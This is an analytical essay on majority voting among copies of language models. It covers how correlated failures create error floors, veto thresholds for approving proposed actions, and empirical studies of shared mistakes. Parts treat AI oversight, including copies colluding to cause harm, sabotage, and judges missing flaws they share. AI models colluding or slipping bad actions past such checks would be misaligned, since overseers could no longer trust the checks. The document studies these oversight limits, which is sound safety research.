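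Agreement was more useful as a reason to trust an answer. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for every model except Gemini, which gained about one point, but roughly four questions in ten went unanswered. A system like MAKER could similarly refer a step to a person when it takes unusually many votes, as step 10,241 did. This would not catch a step on which all the copies make the same mistake, because the vote would end after three calls.

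*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) rules out voting on long written answers because no two replies match. One alternative is to let a stronger model choose. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn of a computer-terminal task and a more capable model select one. Accuracy rose by 5–10%. The proposing models complete about 47% and 73% of these tasks alone, while the selecting models complete 82% and 88%, so the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Christiano's plan can't depend on having a stronger judge.

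### Slips and sabotage

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that very small steps could make AI systems safer as well as more accurate. A call that sees only one narrow subtask is easier to confine and audit, and running several calls independently on each step makes it harder for them to cooperate to cause harm. The researchers did not test this. The failures in their run were slips, such as reading a list from the wrong end. The puzzle included no harmful requests for the model to refuse, and sabotaging it would have served no purpose. The later experiments on websites, documents and terminals measured only whether the agent finished its task or answered correctly, so they don't cover value lapses either.

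## What happens to the arithmetic when copies fail together?

The formulas that Meyerson and colleagues used for MAKER assume that the model has the same failure rate on every step. If the failure rate f(x) varies between inputs, copies fail together more often than those formulas predict, and extra votes may barely help. The damage depends mainly on how many inputs make more than half of the copies fail, and neither the average failure rate nor the correlation between copies is enough to determine that number.

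### Jurors and copies

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being wrong shrinks towards zero as voters are added. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

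Jurors' votes can be correlated even when they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors who never influence one another still hear the same witnesses and may sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities supports both Condorcet's assumption that jurors vote independently and his assumption that each is more likely to be right than wrong. In one of his examples, an innocent defendant says he is guilty to protect the real murderer. Within that trial, the evidence is fixed and nothing else connects the jurors' votes, so independence is a fair assumption. But most of the jurors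 will probably convict, so the second assumption is false. Across all trials, jurors probably are right more often than not, but their mistakes cluster in the trials with misleading evidence, so their votes are not independent.

Copies of a model fit this picture closely. If several copies receive the same prompt and exchange no messages, the software makes separate random draws for each, so their failures on that prompt are independent. Across many prompts their failures are correlated, because one copy's failure suggests that f(x) is high for that prompt. To trust the majority on a particular prompt, a user would have to know that f(x) is below one half for it. Dietrich notes that for juries, finding this out may be even harder than finding the right answer.

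### From f(x) to a correlation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how this variation affects a vote. They considered critical software, such as flight-control programs, for which several programmers write separate versions and the versions vote. They described each input by the proportion of programmers whose versions would fail on it. For copies of a model, f(x) replaces that proportion.

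Two coins illustrate the effect. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60% of the time. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, and independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time. These coins both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, of the time because they respond to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

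The same reasoning gives the correlation between two copies. Let E f be the average of f(x) over the inputs the system receives, and Var f its variance. Two copies both fail on input x with probability f(x)², so over all inputs they both fail with probability E(f²). If their failures were independent overall, this would be (E f)². The difference between the two is exactly Var f. Dividing by the variance of a single vote, which is E f (1 − E f), puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

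ρ = Var f / (E f (1 − E f))

This ρ is measured on the votes. It is 0 only if f(x) is the same on practically every input, and 1 if f(x) is always either 0 or 1, as it is when random sampling is off. Eckhardt and Lee stress that whether failures are independent depends only on whether f(x) varies across inputs, not on how high the failure rate is.

Suppose a model always fails on one input in a million and fails with probability f(x) = 0.0001 on every other input. If it is called once on each of a million different inputs, it fails about 101 times, with about 100 noise failures and one input-driven failure. The failure rate is about 1.01 in 10,000, and ρ is about 0.0099. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the probability that a second copy fails on an input where the first has just failed. That probability is 1% here, which is a hundred times the usual failure rate but still looks small.

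### How many votes are the votes worth?

Correlated votes carry less information than independent ones, and people often express the loss as an effective number of votes. Let σ² be the variance of a single vote. The variance of the sum of n votes contains n terms equal to σ², one for each vote, and n(n − 1) terms equal to ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

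σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives the example of ρ = 0.1, where the average of a thousand votes is about as steady as the average of ten independent ones.

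For the model that always fails on one input in a million, the formula makes voting look safer than it is. Three votes are worth 2.94 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 101. A majority of 101 truly independent votes with this failure rate would be wrong less than once in 10^170 tries, but a majority of the model's copies fails on at least one input in a million, however many vote. The effective number of votes describes how much the share of failing copies varies. A majority goes wrong only when that share exceeds one half, and the variance alone doesn't determine how often this happens.

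### The error floor

On any one input, the share of copies that fail gets closer to f(x) as the number of copies grows. If f(x) is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to succeed. If f(x) is above one half, it becomes almost certain to fail. So with more and more votes, the failure rate over all inputs approaches the share of inputs on which f(x) is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. This is the error floor. (With many possible wrong answers, what counts is whether a wrong one is the most common.)

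Voting makes failure more likely on the inputs that make up the floor, as it does on MAKER's hard steps. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical set of programs that are always right except on inputs where 60% of them fail, so every added version makes the system less reliable. In another of their examples, the failure rate falls until there are seven versions and then rises, because further versions do more harm on the inputs where more than half of versions fail than good on the others.

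They also prove that voting helps on average if, for any given distance, inputs with a failure rate that far below one half are at least as common as inputs with a failure rate that far above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the same condition for juries as a more realistic replacement for Condorcet's assumption that every voter is usually right. The condition is easy to meet when failures are rare, but it permits an error floor.

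The table compares three models with the same average failure rate. The first has the same f(x) on every input. The second is the model that always fails on one input in a million. The third has f(x) = 0.01 on about 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest.

| Number of votes | Same f(x) everywhere: failures per billion inputs | Always fails on one input in a million | Fails 1% of the time on 1% of inputs |
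|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 3 | 31 | 1,030 | 3,010 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 9 | practically 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

For the model with the one-in-a-million inputs, a majority vote of three makes failure about 98 times rarer, at 1.03 in a million, or 1,030 in a billion. Noise causes only 30 of those 1,030 failures. Two more votes remove nearly all of the 30, but no number of votes removes the other 1,000. In a chain of a million steps with inputs drawn the same way, a majority of three has about a 64% chance of getting at least one step wrong, whereas a designer who assumed independence would have expected 3%.

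The last two columns have the same average and the same ρ, about 0.0099, yet one model has an error floor and the other has none. Anyone who compared them with three votes would choose the wrong one for a larger system. For similar reasons, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the problem. Even a much higher ρ doesn't imply a floor. If f(x) is 0.4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, ρ is 0.25, but a majority vote among enough copies will almost never fail.

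ρ can also rise while a model improves. If developers removed every noise failure from the model that always fails on one input in a million, its failure rate would drop from 101 in a million to one, and ρ would rise from 0.01 to 1. Voting would then be useless, but a single call would already be as reliable as the best possible vote had been. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

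Security amplification could lower the floor on the failure rate. If it reduced f(x) on the one-in-a-million inputs from 1 to 0.1, a majority of three would fail 58 times per billion inputs instead of 1,030, and a majority of five would fail about 9 times.

### Estimating the floor from a fitted curve

Nobody can measure f(x) on every input, so researchers often assume a shape for its distribution and fit it to the data. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a credit-risk model of borrowers who default together. Each copy has an unobserved score on each input and fails if the score passes a cutoff. The score is the sum of a part that all copies share on that input and a private part, both drawn from normal distributions. The latent correlation is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the shared part.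 It is also written ρ, but it is a different quantity from the correlation of the votes.

If a single call is right with probability p, greater than one half, the error floor in this model is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With very many copies, the private part is positive for half of them and negative for the rest, so the majority fails whenever the shared part alone passes the cutoff. The shared part has standard deviation √ρ.

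For example, if a model is right 99% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.5, unlimited voting would reduce the failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, dividing by √0.5 gives 3.29, and Φ(−3.29) is about 0.0005. The correlation between votes is only about 0.12 here, so using it in the formula instead of the latent correlation would give far too low a floor.

The formula predicts that voting removes a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. At a latent correlation of 0.5, if a model fails 20% of the time, unlimited voting leaves 58% of its failures. It leaves 5% if the model fails 1% of the time, and 0.07% if the model fails about once in 10,000 times. This happens because the normal curve makes extreme values of the shared part very unlikely. Real models may still have a few inputs that make every copy fail, even where the curve implies that such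 inputs are very unlikely.

The model that always fails on one input in a million shows how large the error can be. Fitting a normal curve to its failure rate and vote correlation gives a latent correlation of about 0.40. The formula then gives a floor of about 2 in a billion, roughly 500 times lower than the true floor of one in a million.

A correlation fitted on common errors may therefore be of little use for predicting very rare ones. Li and Hai could not estimate a correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because those models gave too few contrasting votes to compare. Their test sets had about 400 items each, and a set of that size has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of including an input that occurs once in a million. Christiano's example of an urge to do harm on one day in a million is similarly rare, and for such rare events a fitted correlation depends mostly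 on the assumed curve.

### Requiring more than a majority

A system that checks proposed actions can mistakenly approve a bad action or refuse a good one. Requiring every copy to approve an action before it goes ahead reduces false approvals but increases false refusals.

If each copy wrongly approves a certain bad action with probability f(x), all n copies approve it with probability f(x)^n. When f(x) = 0.6 and any copy can veto the action, it gets through 21.6% of the time with three copies and 0.6% of the time with ten. A majority vote of three approves it 64.8% of the time. A veto can therefore block an action that most copies approve, but not one that every copy approves. If one bad action in a million has f(x) = 1, the false approval rate cannot fall below one in a million, however many copies have a veto.

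Giving each copy a veto also blocks some good actions. If each copy wrongly refuses 1% of them independently, three copies block about 3% and a hundred block about 63%. If the copies always refused the same actions, they would block 1% however many there were. Correlation therefore makes vetoes less protective, but it also means they block fewer good actions. Li and Hai prove that in their model, as copies are added, a group in which each has a veto ends up refusing everything, while a group that needs only one approval ends up accepting everything.

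Intermediate thresholds allow finer control over the trade-off between false approvals and false refusals. Suppose each copy is right 99% of the time about both good and bad actions, with a latent correlation of 0.5 for each. A majority vote among a very large number of copies makes each kind of mistake about once in 2,000 times. If the system requires 90% approval instead, false approvals fall to about 1 in 410,000, but false refusals rise to about 1 in 45. The shared part of the scores must be more extreme for a bad action to pass the higher threshold, but raising the threshold doesn't make the shared part any smaller. Li and Hai also show that when the latent correlations are above zero, no rule based only on the votes can eliminate both kinds of mistake, however many copies vote.

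The best threshold depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Li and Hai tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They chose thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half. Their score weighted the two kinds of mistake by severity, so lower was better. A simple majority scored 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on severity while assuming independence reduced this to 52.50, and accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain came from considering severity, though accounting for correlation changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

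### When everyone agrees

When voters err independently, a unanimous vote is the strongest possible evidence that the answer is right. Shared failures can reverse this. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate how shared failures affect a majority vote among nine voters who are each normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, flawed evidence misleads all nine, and each is then wrong 90% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.75% of cases, compared with 1.96% without shared failures.

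Unanimous votes in this example are wrong 24% of the time, compared with about 21% for votes that split five to four and only about 6% for votes that split seven to two. This is because nine voters who are each right 80% of the time all choose the right answer in only 13% of ordinary cases, whereas misled voters all choose the wrong one in 39% of misleading cases. The result depends on how badly the evidence misleads voters. If misled voters are each wrong 80% of the time instead of 90%, unanimous votes are wrong 10% of the time and are again the most trustworthy.

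This matters for a system that can check only some of its decisions. Checking the closest votes works well against noise failures. But when misled voters are wrong 90% of the time, checking the closest votes in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model reduces the error rate only from 11.75% to 9.98%. Using the same number of checks where they remove the most errors, starting with unanimous votes, reduces it to 6.73%. To apply this policy, a designer would need to know how often shared failures occur, which can't be inferred from the votes alone.

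A system can also use the voters' reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the voters' reasoning at the points where it diverged. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model found the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one voter was right. The discussion in Christiano's scheme can help in a similar way, since a copy that has noticed a mistake can explain it to the others. When f(x) = 1 and every copy makes the same mistake for the same reason, there is no disagreement for either method to use.

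## How often do copies of one model make the same mistake?

On most tasks where researchers have checked, copies of one model fail on largely the same inputs, and voting among them removes few of their mistakes. The clearest exceptions are tasks like the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the prompt contains all the information the model needs and most failures are slips in applying it.

### Early gains and a plateau

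In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which means having a model reason through the same question in several separate calls and taking the most common answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. But *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that voting soon stopped helping, while the chance that at least one call was right kept rising. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) saw the same gap on a larger scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. On a set of real software bugs, the share that at least one call fixed rose from 15.9% with one call to 56% with 250. Where no program could check the answers, however, majority voting levelled off beyond several hundred calls.

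Accuracy levels off as votes are added because voting only finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the 2022 paper's formula implies that about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² calls are enough to identify the more common one with 95% confidence. That is 16 calls for a gap of 50 percentage points and 400 for a gap of ten points. Once the most common answer is clear on nearly every question, more votes change almost nothing. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) adds that more varied samples may not help, because the right answer still has to be the most common.

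These studies measured how accurate the vote was. Work from 2026 measures more directly how often copies fail together.

### One-word verdicts

The votes that Li and Hai used to compare voting thresholds also show how alike the copies of each model are. Each of the 28 models judged 1,557 items: 400 claims paired with evidence, 400 solutions to school mathematics problems (half with a planted arithmetic error), 357 short programs (157 with a small change that made them fail a test), and 400 answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model replied "approve" or "reject" to every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7.

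Li and Hai found that the latent correlation between repeated samples of one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. It averaged about 0.6 for pairs of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from different families. A majority vote among three samples of one model lowered the average loss, a severity-weighted score, by only 0.001, compared with an average loss of about 0.60 for majority votes across all the groups they tested.

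The samples could still have differed despite a latent correlation of 1.00. If one sample makes twenty mistakes and another makes the same twenty plus five more, the estimate is still 1. The format also allowed little random variation, since the verdict depended on a single word. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 90%, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises that to about 96%.

Li and Hai therefore had five models reason step by step about 200 of the claims. The latent correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.98. Even at 0.80, their formula for the error floor implies that if a model is right 80% of the time, unlimited voting would leave 87% of its mistakes uncorrected. Across the interval, that share ranges from 69% to 99%. This check covered only one task, and one of the five models gave no usable estimate.

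### Averaging numerical estimates

For a question such as how much coffee the people at a conference drink, the natural way to combine the copies' estimates is to average them. Voting makes no sense here because copies will rarely give the same number. Errors affect an average differently from a vote.

Suppose the true answer is 1,000, and we average the copies' estimates using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by powers of ten. If the estimates are scattered between 100 and 10,000, the high and low errors can cancel, so the average may be close to 1,000 even if no single estimate is. If the estimates all fall between 8,000 and 12,000, the average will be about 10,000 however many copies contribute. Voting has a threshold, so with enough copies it removes nearly all failures on an input where f(x) is 0.4. Averaging has no such threshold, so any error the copies share on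 a question remains in the average.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured that shared error. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation questions, or about 350 answers per model to each question. They expressed each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

e = μ + c + u

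Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is its average error on this question minus μ, and u is the part of the error that varies between calls. If A is the variance of c over questions and B is the average variance of u, an average of N estimates has an error variance of A + B/N, so more calls reduce only the second term. The correlation between the errors of two calls is A/(A + B), measured on numerical errors rather than on votes or a latent score.

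The correlation between errors had a median of 0.906 across the models, so thirty estimates were worth about 1.10 independent ones. For averages, though not for votes, dividing a single estimate's error variance by this effective number gives exactly the error variance of the combined estimate. In the teams that the researchers ran, averaging thirty estimates reduced a single estimate's error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the errors had been the same size but equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

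The copies answered separately, so they did not influence one another. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question, allowing for differences between runs, teammates' remaining errors were practically uncorrelated. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. This shared trend explained only about 17% of A, and the rest varied from question to question. Mistakes in the answer key could also look like shared errors, but an audit flagged possible mistakes on only 5.5% of the questions.

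Adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the estimates more than four times as spread out, but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

Christiano's copies discuss a decision before they vote, and the researchers also tested the effect of discussion. Teams of five copies saw one another's answers and revised their own over two more rounds. Disagreement within teams fell by 93%, but A barely changed. Copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. A software fault garbled some of the numbers that copies saw, but excluding the affected teams did not change this result. The copies in this test exchanged estimates, whereas Christiano's would judge proposals, and an explanation might reveal a flaw in a proposal that a number can't.

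The models had at most 72 billion weights and ran with their reasoning modes off. On a much smaller set of 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, the correlation was lower, about 0.76, and averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7%. Averaging can therefore help when a model's estimates of the same quantity vary widely.

### Confident and wrong

Copies that agree because they share a mistake can mislead a user who treats agreement as a sign of confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The students asked each question fifty times. Some questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and others from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

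The full GPT-4.1 model was the most consistent on the science questions. In 77% of its sets of fifty samples, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but their majority answer was correct slightly more often, 52% of the time compared with 48% for the full model. Across all the models and question sets, agreement was only weakly correlated with correctness.

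Several students often ran the same question with their own prompts, so Ding could see which mistakes recurred. On 28% of the science questions, every student who asked GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, meaning at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. On two questions, every sample from every student gave the same wrong option, even across different versions of the model.

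The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded exactly which releases they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded release of GPT-4.1. Average agreement was again 89%, and the majority was again right 48% of the time. In a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, agreement was at least 80% on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions.

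Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same, regardless of its letter, on only 56% of the questions. A high f(x) may therefore apply only to one wording or layout of a question.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether fixed answer probabilities for each question are enough to explain wrong majorities. They estimated these probabilities from some of a model's runs, simulated independent draws from them, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in another run. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in wrong majorities. Copies can therefore appear to collude when each is drawing independently from the same lopsided distribution.

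On Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced only 81–93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59–78% on the mathematics questions. Differences between the students' prompts could explain the rest, because all fifty calls in a run shared one student's prompt, while the simulation relied on runs with other prompts. Zhang and colleagues more than accounted for the gap when they let preferences vary between runs. But they had no GPT-4.1 data from a fixed prompt, so they couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

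### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives random sampling more chances to change the result. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their weights. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions eight times in each mode.

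On average across the question sets, reasoning reduced the share of questions that most samples got wrong from 36.9% to 13.6%. These are roughly the questions on which f(x) is above one half. The error floor may be somewhat lower than these shares, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

But reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, and the pattern held when Althoubi counted only questions that both modes often got wrong. On the same set of problems, taking eight samples instead of one removed about a quarter of the mistakes for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

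This result is compatible with Li and Hai's finding that reasoning made copies less correlated, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Hai's models had only two possible replies, so their correlation measures whether copies fail on the same items. Althoubi measured whether copies that have both failed give the same wrong answer. Reasoning can make a model less likely to fail repeatedly on a question and still make its remaining mistakes more alike.

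### Slips and misconceptions

These results look very different from those of the Towers of Hanoi test, in which no step failed in both runs. In that test, a call could go wrong only by misapplying what was in its prompt, and sampling again usually avoided the mistake. Answering an estimation question depends on what the model learned in training. If a model has learned the wrong population for a country, all its copies share that mistake in their weights, and sampling again is unlikely to produce the right figure.

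Arbuzov and colleagues summarise earlier research that supports this distinction. Gaps in knowledge cause similar failures in every sample, while slips in reasoning vary from sample to sample. This would explain why self-consistency helped so much on school mathematics, where the problem supplies the figures and the model has to work through them correctly. Long tasks can offer even more chances to slip. In *Aviary* (2024), a majority vote raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for agents that used software tools to answer biology questions, with the largest gains from the first four samples. The vote excluded runs that failed or ended with an unsure answer, which may account for some of the improvement.

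The type of task isn't enough to predict which kind of error will dominate, though, since even the Towers of Hanoi had a step on which about half the copies failed. Arbuzov and colleagues say they have no numerical test for predicting it either, and can tell only by seeing whether voting helps.

The strongest correlations come from difficult questions, such as the science questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong about half the time. They don't show that copies also make the same rare mistakes on easy steps, such as those in the Towers of Hanoi.

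### Resampling the same inputs

To measure this for a particular system, a tester collects inputs like those the system will receive, calls the model ten or more times on each with the same prompt and sampling settings, and records the share of calls that fail. That share estimates f(x), the probability that the model fails on input x. A histogram of these shares shows whether failures are spread thinly across many inputs or concentrated in a few.

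The table shows what a tester could expect after calling each of three models ten times on each of 1,000 inputs, if every model fails in 10% of calls.

| Failures in ten calls | f(x) = 0.1 on every input | Always fails on 5% of inputs, and about 5% of the time on the rest | Always fails on 10% of inputs, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 inputs | 553 inputs | 900 inputs |
| 1–2 | 581 | 384 | 0 |
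| 3–5 | 70 | 13 | 0 |
| 6–9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The shared failures show up in the inputs on which the model failed all ten times. Unlimited voting would remove almost all failures for the model with the same f(x) on every input, half of them for the model with a mixture, and none for the model that either always or never fails on a given input.

Calling the model twice on each input is enough to measure how often a second copy fails where the first did. In the table's examples, when the first copy fails, the second also fails 10%, 53% and 100% of the time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures a closely related quantity, the fraction of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, and error is the squared difference from the right answer, this fraction is the probability that a second copy succeeds where the first failed.

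But two calls can't show whether f(x) is above or below one half on a particular input, which determines whether voting helps there. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that estimating the full distribution takes many repeated calls per input. Even with ten calls, if f(x) is 0.4, a majority will fail about 17% of the time, wrongly suggesting that voting does harm on that input. With a hundred calls, the chance of this falls below 2%.

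The tester also has to check the inputs that always fail, because a mistake in the answer key looks like a shared failure. Mehta found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently across runs on a hard question, and 52 of them were scored as wrong. Only about 70% of those 52 were the model's mistakes. The hard questions were also defined as ones the tested models usually got wrong, so a high share of wrong answers was expected.

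Testing for rare failures requires using the same budget for more inputs and fewer repeats. A tester needs about three million different inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of a kind that occurs once in a million, and repeating a smaller set doesn't raise that chance. Calling the model once on each input and repeating only those that fail takes fewer calls than repeating every input. This oversamples inputs with a high f(x), since an input that always fails is ten times as likely to be selected as one that fails 10% of the time. Dividing the number of selected inputs at each value of f(x) by that value corrects for this.

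## Do different models or varied instructions break the correlation?

Copies of one model share their weights, so they tend to fail alike. To reduce this, a designer could replace the copies with models from several developers, give each copy different instructions, or have the copies argue before they vote. Using different models helps most. Li and Hai found a lower latent correlation between models from different families than between copies of one model. Even so, separately built models fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, as do programs written by separate people.

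### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some designers of critical software hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

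Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with roughly 130 expected if the failures had been independent.

The programs' failures were clearly correlated, but voting would still have worked fairly well. A majority of three programs picked at random would have failed about 37 times per million inputs, compared with about 700 for a single program and about one if failures had been independent. No more than eight programs failed on any one input, so a majority of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs, with no sign of an error floor.

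### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks, and every pair of models exceeded the random rate.

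Some of these models are closely related, but their names don't reliably show which ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

On the smaller leaderboard, how often two models made the same mistake depended more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, when two models of average accuracy from different developers are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Having the same developer adds about 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. One possible reason is that accurate models rarely miss easy questions, so the questions they both miss tend to have a tempting wrong option.

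This measure doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. A pair that rarely did would still score 100% if their wrong answers matched each time. Some of the agreement also comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and on six others 36 of them did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

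Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

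Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than expected by chance. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so it also reflects differences in confidence. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

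Shared mistakes also affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, against 41%). Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

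A judge will tend to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Likewise, a copy in Christiano's scheme is unlikely to reject a bad proposal that it would have made itself. Using a different model as the judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

### Voting in a mixed group

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 74.6% for the average model. The vote was therefore a clear improvement for anyone who didn't know which model to pick, although the researchers conclude that majority voting does not help. It fell short of the best model partly because all votes counted equally, including those of the weakest models, which were right less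 than 60% of the time.

Shared errors limited the vote too. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Adding models that lack the same information wouldn't help with these questions.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses among four options would include a correct one 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers.

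Giving better models more weight can make a mixed group more accurate than its best member. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models on 1,560 questions. A simple majority did much worse than the best model. They then took eight samples from each model and weighted the models by reliability, estimated from patterns of agreement without an answer key. This raised accuracy from 63.0% to 76.9%, just above the best model. Most of the gain over that model came from school arithmetic, where a model that was weak overall was the strongest, and copies of a single model can't complement each other in this way.

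The method was also overconfident, assigning its answers an average probability of 99.1% when only 76.9% were right. One reason is that it counted the eight samples from each model as eight separate pieces of evidence.

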